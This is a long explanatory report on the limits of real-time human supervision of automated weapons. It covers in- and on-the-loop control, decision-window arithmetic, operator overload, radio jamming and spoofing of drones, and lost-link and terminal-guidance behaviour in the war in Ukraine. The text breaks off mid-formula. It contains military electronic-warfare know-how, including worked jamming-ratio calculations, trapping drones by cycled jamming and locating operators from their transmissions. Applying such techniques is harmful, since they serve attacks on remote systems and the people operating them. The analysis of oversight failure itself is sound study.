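# Why real-time human supervision of AI systems can fail: communications denial, response speed and operator overload

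## What supervising a machine in real time requires

Real-time human supervision means a person watches a machine while it works and can step in before its actions take effect. Armed forces often cite it as a safeguard on automated weapons. A computer may find and track the targets, but someone at a screen can approve, stop or correct what it does. This safeguard depends on conditions that do not always hold. An enemy can cut the radio link between the person and the machine. An attack can unfold faster than anyone can judge it. One operator may also have too many machines or decisions to attend to in the time available.

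In supervisory control, a machine runs a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. The theory comes largely from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) quotes his 1992 definition for an audience of air-defence officers. In it, operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" whose sensors and actuators connect it to the task. Sheridan's interest began with spaceflight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, which rules out steering the craft moment by moment, so he proposed that the craft handle the details while the ground set the goals. Supervisory control can therefore work over a link too slow for direct control, but the link must still be good enough for whatever part of the job stays with the person.

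### In, on and out of the loop

Supervised systems differ in how much control they leave to a person. The Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can illustrate the main arrangements. Suppose its radar picks up a fast object and its computer classifies the object as a hostile missile. In semi-automatic mode, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. An arrangement like this, in which the machine cannot act until a person approves, is called having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator vetoes the launch, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The human is then on the loop, meaning that the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings,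 Mitchell and Sheridan, puts the time for that veto at about 15 seconds. If the veto and the abort command were removed, the human would be out of the loop, because the battery would fire on its own classification and the crew would learn of it afterwards.

The two arrangements differ in practice when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a dead radio. With a human in the loop, the system holds fire until the operator approves, so a real missile may get through. With a human on the loop, it fires unless the operator intervenes, so it may kill a pilot on its own side if the computer has misclassified a friendly aircraft. Which arrangement is safer depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

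Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and his co-authors reproduce, marks the same boundaries. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto it. From level seven up, it acts first, and these levels differ mainly in whether and when the operator is told.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) disputes the view that approval of every action is the strongest form of human control. It argues that a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and provides no oversight once approval becomes routine. It assigns real oversight to the person on the loop, who judges the system from some distance. This is a sound objection to routine approval, but it does not show that a veto is better than an approval when both get real attention. An inattentive person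 on the loop provides no oversight either, and the weapon fires because nobody vetoes it.

The official categories of weapon do not correspond to these terms. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator"; the 2023 revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The category explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023), so an autonomous weapon may well have a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, the Patriot crew in the example turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by changing a mode setting.

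According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 looks beyond the human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In such systems, the person vetoes actions instead of approving them, and the value of that veto as a safeguard depends on whether the person can act in time.

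### One act of supervision

Suppose again that the system is in automatic mode, but the object is in fact a friendly jet on its way home. The operator can save it only if every step in a chain of events is completed. The radar measures the jet's position and speed, and the computer labels it a missile. That report travels to the operator's screen, over a few metres of cable or through a satellite. The operator notices the symbol, works out that the label is wrong and decides to veto. The order travels back, and the launcher holds fire or the interceptor breaks off. Finally, the screen has to show whether the order took effect, so that the operator knows whether to try something else. Hawley and his co-authors call such a system "closed loop", meaning that one can follow the flow of information from any point and arrive back there.

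The operator needs situational awareness, which in the standard account by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Here the operator must perceive a track at a certain height and speed, understand that a friendly aircraft would fly this way, and foresee that the battery will fire on it within seconds. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. They may see the symbol but take it for a missile, or recognise the jet but not realise that a launch is imminent.

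Situational awareness is harder to measure than to define. Cummings and colleagues report that asking operators test questions during a task may disrupt it, that operators' ratings of their own awareness are of limited use, and that researchers dispute how closely awareness is related to performance. The three levels are best read as a list of things that take time and can go wrong, not as a score that certifies an operator as ready.

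### Three conditions

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that effective supervision requires a usable mental picture of the system, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene, time to act, and a manageable number of things to watch. The physical requirements among these can be restated as three conditions that an engineer could check.

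The first requirement is a communications link that works in both directions. An operator who receives the machine's reports but can't send it orders can only watch a mistake happen, and one who can send orders but receives no reports doesn't know when to stop the machine. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of civilian AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done.

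The second condition concerns time. Call the decision window *W*: the time between the moment a person could first see the need for a decision and the last moment at which it can change the outcome. The clock starts when the evidence reaches the machine's sensors and runs until the harm is past preventing. Everything in the chain has to fit inside it:

*W* > *d*₁ + *J* + *d*₂ + *S*

Here *d*₁ is the delay on the report, *J* is the time the person takes to perceive, understand, foresee and decide, *d*₂ is the delay on the order, and *S* is the time the machine takes to stop. If the person must approve an action rather than halt it, *S* is the time the action takes, such as an interceptor's flight to its target.

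The inequality can fail even with a perfect link. The Patriot operator sits close to the equipment, so both delays are tiny, but Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to sort out false radar targets and also check by other means whether a track is friend or foe, so *J* alone exceeds *W*. *J* also depends on more than the person. Richard and colleagues review evidence that operators who monitor a system detect failures later and need time to reconstruct what it is doing before they can intervene. In remote supervision, the time available was among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and it often mattered more than their experience.

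Designers can sometimes give supervisors more time to intervene. A longer-range radar detects incoming objects earlier, and a supervisor can still stop an interceptor after launch if it accepts abort commands in flight. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests slowing a system down, or narrowing what it may decide alone, until its supervisors can keep up. That could work for a warehouse robot, but it helps much less in air defence, where the speed of the attack determines how quickly the system must respond.

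The third condition is that the operator has enough time for all the decisions the machines require. If each machine requires four decisions an hour and each decision takes three minutes, one machine takes up 12 minutes of every hour, and five take up the whole hour, leaving no time to watch the surroundings. Even an operator whose average workload is manageable can be overloaded, because the demands do not arrive evenly. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how the attention of people supervising self-driving vehicles drifts during long routine stretches, until a rare hazard requires them to think hard and intervene fast.

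The conditions also affect one another. A slow link leaves the operator less time to respond, and with two machines, one may have to wait while the operator deals with the other. The worked example shows both effects, and all its numbers are invented except the 15-second window. The operator takes 8 seconds to judge each alarm, and the machine takes 1 second to stop. In the last two rows, a second alarm comes 3 seconds after the first, so it waits 5 seconds while the operator finishes judging the first.

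| Alarm | Report delay | Wait for attention | Judgement | Order delay | Stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm, instant link | 0 s | 0 s | 8 s | 0 s | 1 s | 9 s |
| Single alarm, 1 s delay each way | 1 s | 0 s | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s | 11 s |
| Second of two alarms, instant link | 0 s | 5 s | 8 s | 0 s | 1 s | 14 s |
| Second of two alarms, 1 s delay each way | 1 s | 5 s | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s | 16 s |

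Only the last case misses the 15-second window. The operator can cope with either the delay or the second alarm, but not both. If testers tried the slow link with one alarm, then the double alarm on a perfect link, the system would pass both tests and they would miss the failure. Cutting the judgement time *J* from 8 seconds to 6 would satisfy the inequality, but it would leave the operator less time to notice that the label is wrong.

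### Four cases that people confuse

When critics or officials say that human supervision of a system "does not work", they may mean any of four things, which have different remedies.

Supervision may be impossible because the communications link is lost or because the time available is shorter than the steps needed to intervene would take, and training cannot fix either problem. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of automated fuel-injector pumps, which run too quickly for human oversight, so engineers control them through limits built in beforehand. Whether supervision is possible depends on the system's design and the conditions it operates in. An operator may be able to supervise an air-defence battery when it engages a slow drone but not when it engages a ballistic missile.

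Real-time supervision can make results worse on balance even when the operator has the communications link, the time and the attention it requires, for instance if the operator overrides more correct classifications than wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that human oversight can introduce errors and biases. Finding out whether it does so in a given system requires comparing results with and without the interventions.

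Real-time supervision may be possible but take more resources than an organisation is willing to commit. An army might be able to assign a trained officer and a dedicated satellite channel to every drone, but decide against it. Passi and Singh observe the same pressure in office software, where an AI agent loses much of its practical value if the user has to review every action. Deciding against supervision may be reasonable, but an organisation that calls supervision impossible avoids having to defend that decision.

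Supervision may also be nominal, with a person present who cannot affect the result. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include people as a formality, without being designed to enable or respect their judgement. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, command of their own faculties (which an exhausted operator lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Identifying which of these is missing can help explain why a system with a human supervisor still lacks an effective safeguard.

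Nominal supervision is the hardest of the four to detect because it looks like real supervision from the outside. Richard and colleagues warn that when officers approve nearly every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision. A high approval rate does not prove this by itself, since attentive officers would also approve nearly every recommendation from an accurate system. The test is whether operators refuse the wrong recommendations, which is why the same researchers want militaries to record refusals and the reasons for them.

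Supervision becomes nominal whenever an organisation keeps an operator at the console after the time available to intervene has become too short to use. The operator then becomes what Passi and Singh, using an established phrase, call a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

### Before, during and after

People can exercise judgement over a machine before and after it acts, as well as through live supervision. A commander can authorise an air-defence battery's automatic mode in advance, restricting the area it covers and the kinds of target it may engage. After an engagement, investigators can go through the recordings and change the software, the rules or the training. Sheridan lists the supervisor's functions as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Only monitoring and intervening have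 to happen while the machine is acting.

Writers on AI use different terms for the types of human supervision. Passi and Singh distinguish steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time, "oversight" for later review and governance, and "supervision" for both. A promise of "human oversight" may therefore mean either an operator with a veto or a committee that meets every quarter.

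The three kinds of judgement are not interchangeable. Limits set beforehand need no communications link or fast reactions, but they cover only the situations that someone foresaw and managed to specify. Review afterwards has no 15-second deadline, and one reviewer can work through the records of many machines. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* predicts that delayed review will spread for that reason. Such review can protect the next friendly jet from the same misclassification, but only the live veto comes in time to protect the first one.

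## How contact with a remote system is lost

A drone operator depends on two streams of data. The control station sends the drone commands, such as turn, climb, release or stop, and the drone sends back video and status reports, such as position and battery charge. Each stream has its own transmitter and receiver, and each receiver has to pick a faint signal out of everything else that reaches its antenna. The link fails if the signal arrives too weak, something stronger covers it, a false signal replaces it, or it arrives too late to use.

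### Jamming

Jamming drowns a radio signal in stronger interference so that the receiver cannot recover it. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer with the call sign "Secret", describing his unit's work, compares the drone's signal to a song playing from a speaker. The basic method is to bring a bigger speaker, and a subtler one is to add a second rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the words.

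Whether jamming works depends mainly on how strong it is, compared with the wanted signal, at the receiver's antenna. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, gives the power that reaches a receiver from any transmitter as

*P*ᵣ = *P G G*ᵣ λ² / (4π*R*)²

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* its antenna gain (how far the antenna concentrates power towards the receiver), *G*ᵣ the gain of the receiving antenna, λ the wavelength and *R* the distance. Dividing the jammer's received power by the operator's cancels the wavelength and the receiving antenna. What remains is the jamming-to-signal ratio:

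*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ*G*ⱼ / *P*ₜ*G*ₜ) × (*R*ₜ / *R*ⱼ)²

with *j* for the jammer and *t* for the operator's transmitter. Take a 1-watt control station 10 km from the drone and a 10-watt jammer 1 km from it, with equal antennas. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer, so the ratio is 10 × 100 = 1,000. Engineers write this as 30 decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm. Most of the jammer's advantage comes from distance. A drone on an attack flies away from its operator and towards whatever the jammer protects, so the ratio gets worse all the way in.

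A ratio above 1 doesn't always break the link, because many receivers can tolerate some interference. In one of the Academy's exercises, a radio-guided missile keeps its link until the jamming is about 17 times (12 decibels) as strong as the signal. With that tolerance, the 10-watt jammer would cut off the drone from up to about 7.7 km away. The operator could restore the link only by moving to within 1.3 km of the drone. The table applies the same tolerance to some other changes.

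| Change to the worked example | Ratio | Decibels | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | Broken |
| Jammer 5 km from the drone | 40 | 16 | Broken |
| Jammer 10 km from the drone | 10 | 10 | Holds |
| Operator's antenna has ten times the gain | 100 | 20 | Broken |
| Jammer spreads its power over 100 channels | 10 | 10 | Holds |

The model leaves out hills, buildings and trees. It also ignores the ground, which reflects part of the signal and, for antennas close to it, makes power fall with roughly the fourth power of distance. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses that steeper rule for two radios 3 km apart, with a jammer 4 km from one of them. The jamming at that radio is twice as strong as the signal, but if the jammer moves back 1 km, the signal is stronger. In the worked example, the steeper rule gives a ratio of 100,000 instead of 1,000 if all antennas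 are at the same height, though the square law suits a drone high in the air better.

The formula also omits bandwidth. Only jamming power within the receiver's channel interferes with the signal. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains that a jammer covering ten times the channel's bandwidth puts only about a tenth of its power into that channel. The formula is therefore better for judging how much a change will help than for predicting the exact distance at which a drone will lose contact.

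### Losing the picture or the controls

Warrington distinguishes links jammed in both directions from links jammed in only one. One-way failure is common because jamming acts on receivers, and the two receivers are in different places. In the worked example, the jammer is 1 km from the drone, which receives the commands, but about 10 km from the operator, who receives the video. If the drone also transmits with 1 watt, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the operator's end is only about 10 decibels. If both receivers can tolerate 12 decibels, the operator can no longer control the drone but still receives its video.

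The opposite failure, losing the video feed, happens when the jammer is near the operator or tuned to the video channel. Video carries far more data than commands do, so it usually needs a cleaner signal, and it often uses a separate frequency. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* describes pilots who lose the picture from working aircraft. Russian and Ukrainian crews have responded by moving their video to higher frequencies, some of which Secret's unit cannot detect or jam.

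Losing the video is the less serious failure because the supervisor can still call off the attack as a precaution, even though they can no longer judge the target.

### False signals

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. For a time, Secret's unit posed as a drone's operator and sent it a command to disconnect and reconnect. The drone dropped its real controller, found no new one and fell to the ground. Such methods work only until the other side changes its software, and Secret told The Kyiv Independent that one could stop working overnight.

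Interference with satellite navigation is a separate problem, because a drone can lose its position even when the link to its operator is perfect. Dima (2026) reports in *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* that during air raids on Kyiv, a Ukrainian system called Lima disrupts navigation so thoroughly that residents' phones sometimes show them in Peru. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military radio, estimated that jamming diverted about 40% of the drones that attacked the capital in early autumn 2026. That figure comes from one side of the war, and a diverted drone can still hit people when it crashes. Russia responded by adding radio control so that operators could steer the drones in real time, and its strikes on bridges and depots became more effective in October. Radio control depends on a link that can also be jammed, and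 Ukraine built a new system to do this.

### Horizon, water and delay

Contact can also fail without enemy action. At the frequencies drones use, radio travels in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve blocks it beyond a certain distance. For an antenna *h* metres up, the maximum distance in kilometres to a radio at ground level is about 4.1 × √*h*. A drone at 100 metres is in radio line of sight from up to 41 km away, but if it dives to 10 metres, that distance shrinks to 13 km. An operator with a low antenna more than 13 km away therefore loses contact with the drone in the last seconds of its attack. This is one reason designers add terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself onto a target the operator has already chosen.

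A relay aircraft or satellite can carry signals beyond the horizon, but contact then depends on that relay. If twenty drones share one relay aircraft, a single missile can end contact with all of them. Satellites are harder to reach, though China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed one of their own in a test. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has 11,150 satellites according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*, so the loss of one leaves many others overhead. A force that rents capacity on one large satellite has no such backup.

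Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs an ordinary drone signal within a few centimetres. Navies reach submerged submarines at very low frequencies, around 20 kilohertz, but even those signals lose about two-thirds of their power with every metre of depth. They can carry short text messages but not pictures. The submarine can't reply the same way because the transmitting antenna is too big for it to carry.

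Sound travels well under water, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. A report from an undersea drone 10 km away takes nearly 7 seconds to arrive, and an order takes as long to return. That exchange would use up more than 13 of the 15 seconds a Patriot crew has for its veto. Sound also carries too little data over such distances for live video. An undersea drone that needs close supervision must therefore trail a cable or put an antenna above the surface, where an enemy may see it.

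Radio signals are also delayed over long distances. A geostationary satellite orbits at about 36,000 km, so a signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. The picture has to make that trip to reach the operator, and the operator's response has to make it to reach the drone, so the total delay is almost half a second, not counting the operator's reaction time. A drone at 160 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. This makes it very hard to steer into a moving lorry, but it hardly matters to an operator who wants to cancel a strike two minutes ahead. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's, at around 550 km, cut the travel time to a few thousandths of a second, plus whatever the equipment adds.

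### Transmitting reveals the operator

An enemy can locate a control station from its radio transmissions by comparing the signal's direction or arrival time at several receivers. The detection range depends mostly on the height of the receiving antenna. Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Hindustan Times that a lorry with a 10-metre antenna can detect transmitters about 13 km away, while the same receiver on a drone at 1,000 metres can detect them 130 km away. Both figures match the formula for the distance to the radio horizon.

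The German manufacturer Aaronia claims that three drones carrying its receivers can locate a transmitter to within 25 metres from up to 75 km away. The equipment is new, and a crowded front line will be a harder test than a demonstration. A smaller receiver from the American firm Sky Spy weighs 500 grams and located "hostile" radios from a small quadcopter during an exercise in Estonia. It can also fly the quadcopter towards a transmitter and film it so that its operator can confirm the target.

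The simplest answer to jamming is to transmit with more power, but this also makes the station easier to detect. Ten times the power improves the signal-to-jamming ratio by 10 decibels. Because received power falls with the square of distance, it also lets an enemy's receiver pick up the station from about three times as far away, as long as the horizon allows. The people at the station are also targets. *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that a Reuters crew watched Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone at a base for Russian drone pilots.

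### What it costs to keep a link

One remedy is to switch to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming yet, but this works only temporarily. TechRadar reports that a frequency stayed usable for about six months in 2023 and now lasts three months or less. Ukraine's government buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and by the time they arrive, units at the front have often switched to other frequencies. One workshop refits up to 2,000 drones a month, mostly by replacing their video transmitters.

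The best-known refit is that of the RQ-20A Puma, a hand-launched American reconnaissance drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones*, jamming had grounded all the Pumas the United States supplied in 2023, until a communications kit called Palych revived them and raised their range from 16 to 50 km. The kit's maker, Rise Technologies, gave a more modest account to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. In *В Україні суттєво "прокачали" американські дрони Puma*, the military hands over one aircraft, and the company refits it and tests the link in a laboratory and then in the field. The soldiers say their own unit's Pumas stand unused because the original link is too easy to jam. This is good evidence that the refit can work and that one unit had stopped flying the aircraft, but not that 500 drones are back in service.

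Palych shifts the drone's existing link to another band, and the crew can choose one that avoids local interference, including from their own side's jammers. The airborne part weighs 115 grams and draws 5 to 7 watts from the drone's battery. The company expects this to add six to eight months to the useful life of civilian drones at the front, according to РБК-Україна's *Дрони служитимуть до 8 місяців*. The Pumas had been idle because they lacked a fairly small part, so live supervision of them was possible but unavailable until somebody paid for the change.

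Frequency hopping automates the change of frequency. The two radios switch channels together in a secret sequence. SINCGARS, a US military radio, hops 111 times a second, and newer radios hop thousands of times a second. A jammer on a fixed frequency then hits the link only occasionally. A jammer that covers the whole band has less power on each channel, which is why the ratio in the worked example fell from 1,000 to 10. Warrington also describes reactive jammers, which detect a transmission and immediately jam it. Hopping requires a wide band of spectrum and exact timing at both ends, and a jammer that is close enough can still defeat it. Moving the jammer in the example from 1 km to 250 metres away raises the ratio from 10 to 160.

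Directional antennas extend range by concentrating power in one direction. The Anklav jammer has a stated range of 40 km with directional antennas and 20 km with omnidirectional ones (Janes, 2022). A control station can extend its range the same way, which also makes it harder to detect from the side, but the antenna has to stay pointed at a moving drone. Ukraine's Vampire bomber drones now carry an antenna with several receivers. Jamming all of them at once is hard but not impossible, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

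A flying relay carries an antenna high enough to maintain radio contact over hills and beyond the horizon. The Ukrainian firm Roboneers sells one that passes data to operators and nearby drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company Roboneers unveils upgraded drone designed to boost aerial connectivity* (2026). However, a relay is a second aircraft to launch, power and protect, and it adds a second link that can be jammed. Its height also exposes its transmissions to distant receivers.

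A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam or trace. It trails the cable, which is thinner than fishing line, back to the operator. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who held part of its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, the drones helped make that position untenable. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, although relying on a single road would have made its convoys vulnerable to any drone that could get through.

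A fibre drone can fly only as far as its cable allows, which is now 30 to 50 km. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov* (2025), the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov calls these drones heavy, slow and sensitive to wind. Ukrainian troops have also tried cutting the cables. Demand has raised the price of good fibre from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the cable for a 30 km drone can cost almost $1,000, compared with about $300 for a Starlink terminal. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* reports that some manufacturers are going back to wireless control because of the cost.

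### When denial is total, partial or temporary

For years, satellite links looked like the best of these options because the terminal sends a narrow beam upwards, which a jammer on the ground can hardly reach, and the horizon doesn't block it. In 2026, Ukrainian crews lost these links in two ways.

The first was jamming. Russia deployed a system called Volna Kupol Garant, which directs strong interference at the satellites instead of the terminals, in the 14 to 14.5 gigahertz band that the satellites receive. By July Beskrestnov had counted about ten. Each fills six trailers, costs 150 million roubles and disrupts Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. If that area is a circle, it is about 5 km across, and a drone flying at 160 km/h crosses it in about two minutes. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys New Volna Kupol Garant EW Systems to Jam Starlink* notes that the system's own emissions make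 it easy to find. A crew commander told Reuters that after one Ukrainian regiment hit such a site, its Starlink drones flew without problems. The jamming was local and ended with the strike, though Russia could close the gaps in coverage by building more jammers.

The second came from the provider's side. In mid-October 2026 Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to disconnect terminals that moved faster than about 160 km/h. Drones across Ukraine drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. CBS News reported that the limit followed from a decision by Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX; Musk says that the US military sets any such limits, and officials in Washington deny having done so. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister announced that full service was back, according to KSAT's *Ukraine says Starlink speed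 limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). In early November the limit returned over Russian-occupied territory. It was still in place on 27 November, when military sources described cancelled missions and very heavy drone losses in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Better antennas or more power can't overcome a limit set on the provider's side. Ukrainian units have fallen back on relays, which one source suggested to Mint are a cumbersome substitute.

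Russian forces lost service more completely in February, when SpaceX and Ukraine restricted it in the country to a list of approved terminals. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to The Insider's *No connection*, although the loss of service would not have been the only cause. The restriction did not end Russian remote control. The Institute for the Study of War describes a turn to mesh networks, in which radios relay messages to one another, and to large drones that carry smaller ones forward.

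Total loss of contact usually requires either a physical barrier or control of a point that all the traffic must pass through. An undersea drone without a cable faces such a barrier. A drone beyond the horizon can be cut off if its only relay is lost or its satellite account is closed. Jamming more often blocks one direction of the link, one frequency band or one area, and lasts only until someone changes frequency or destroys the jammer.

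For a supervisor, a short loss of contact can matter as much as a permanent one. A two-minute gap is harmless on the way to the target, but if it covers all the time the operator has to decide, the operator cannot veto the attack. Russia has placed its jammers near towns and military facilities, where the targets are, so contact is most likely to fail when an operator would need to call off the attack.

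## What a system does after contact is lost

When a drone loses its communications link, it follows instructions that its makers or operators programmed in advance, known as its lost-link behaviour. A person chose that response, but without seeing the scene in which the drone would carry it out. The possible responses differ in how much they leave the drone to decide, from where to land to which vehicle to destroy.

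### From landing to searching

The simplest response is for the drone to land, fall or destroy itself. The mission fails, and a drone that lands intact gives the enemy its hardware, maps and software. One that comes down in a town with its warhead aboard may kill people on the ground. An enemy who learns that a type of drone responds this way can bring down every one in range with a jammer. A false signal may do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes spoofing meant to make a drone register that it is much higher than it is, so that it destroys itself.

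A drone can instead turn back. This may save the aircraft, and the link may recover as the drone moves away from the jammer. But the drone needs to know its position, which jamming may also prevent, and its course can reveal the launch site to an enemy. Some drones turn back only as far as the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret, the Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer, told The Kyiv Independent that his unit exploits this by jamming a drone until it turns back, then stopping so that it regains its signal and comes forward again. By repeating this, the unit can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

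That drone does what its designers intended at every step. The flaw is that it cancels its retreat every time the signal returns. Sending it home for good after the third interruption would break the cycle, but then three short bursts of jamming would end the mission.

Waiting suits short losses of contact. The drone hovers or circles until the link returns, which uses fuel and makes it an easy target for gunners. If it waits inside a jammed area, it may never regain the link.

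A drone that completes a planned route after losing contact must navigate without its operator. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian drones compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. Russia's Geran-4 attack drone has a similar system called Susanin. A reconnaissance drone that finishes its route risks little beyond its own loss, but an armed drone may arrive to carry out a decision that no longer fits the situation, and nobody can redirect it around an ambush.

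A drone that follows its planned route after losing contact can also carry out an attack. In June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from lorries hidden near Russian air bases. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that, according to Ukraine, some of the drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along their planned routes, and had warheads that activated automatically when they detected targets.

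The drone has two remaining responses. It can strike a target that the operator has already chosen, but the situation may have changed by the time it arrives. It can also search for any target of a given class, but it may pick the wrong object, and an enemy can use decoys to make that more likely.

Delegating less to a system does not always make it safer. A bomber that loses contact can crash into a block of flats without having selected any target. Predictable behaviour does not always make a weapon safer either. Commanders need to know what a drone will do out of contact, but an enemy who also knows can provoke that response. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, quotes a warning about such "behavioral hacking". A designer could randomise the response, but then the drone's own side could not predict it either.

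### Terminal guidance, step by step

In terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone by hand until the target appears on the video feed, then marks it. According to an early account in Janes, this usually happens 500 to 1,000 metres from the target, which is also the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to operate. Onboard software stores the target's appearance and searches for it in each new video frame. If the target drifts to the left of the image, the software turns the drone left. These corrections need only the camera, the computer and the flight controls, so when jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot loses the video but the drone keeps steering until it hits.

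Simple tracking software follows a patch of pixels and can lose it in a shadow. Newer software recognises the kind of object and can find it again after it passes behind trees, but it may confuse similar objects. If a lorry drives under a bridge and two similar lorries come out, the software may follow the wrong one. Whether the weapon still attacks only what the operator selected therefore depends on how long and how widely the software may search after losing its target. Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications may attack only targets that an operator has already selected.

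The operator still decides what to attack and when, but cannot abort the attack after contact is lost. A drone at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. In that time, a family car may pull up beside the target, soldiers may raise their hands, or the target vehicle may turn out to belong to the operator's own side.

The operator also loses the best view of the target. Suppose the camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. A lorry 6 metres long, seen from the side, spans about 8 pixels at 500 metres and 38 at 100 metres. At 500 metres the operator can perhaps tell that it is a vehicle, but is unlikely to know whose it is. A zoom lens or a second drone overhead can make up for this. Without either, jamming that starts at 500 metres forces the operator to commit before seeing the target clearly.

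An operator who hands over the steering of a system can still supervise it if the link survives. The pilot of LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, can still detonate it by remote control after the guidance has taken over.

### Use and success rates in Ukraine

Terminal guidance was unusual in Ukraine two years ago and is now common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and, in 2026, the fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry told LB.ua that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with some form of AI (*У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі*, 2026).

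In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported that successful AI-guided strikes had grown tenfold since January. The figure counts successful strikes, so it would rise with the number of guided drones even if each drone were no more likely to hit its target.

The best-known hit rate comes from a single brigade. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data showing that the brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The module costs about $70, which adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone. That increase in the hit rate cuts the number of drones used per hit from five to 1.25, which cost no more than 1.5 drones without the module. If the module only doubled the hit rate to 40%, the bottom of the range DroneXL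 gives for its effect, each hit would still cost no more than three ordinary drones. Armies therefore have good reason to buy the module even if the 80% figure proves too high.

AI guidance used to struggle with moving targets. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI guidance his unit had tried was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. In the ministry's 2026 trial, each drone flew 2 km, locked onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and attacked it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

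Three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. If a module hits with probability *p* on each attempt, it passes with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

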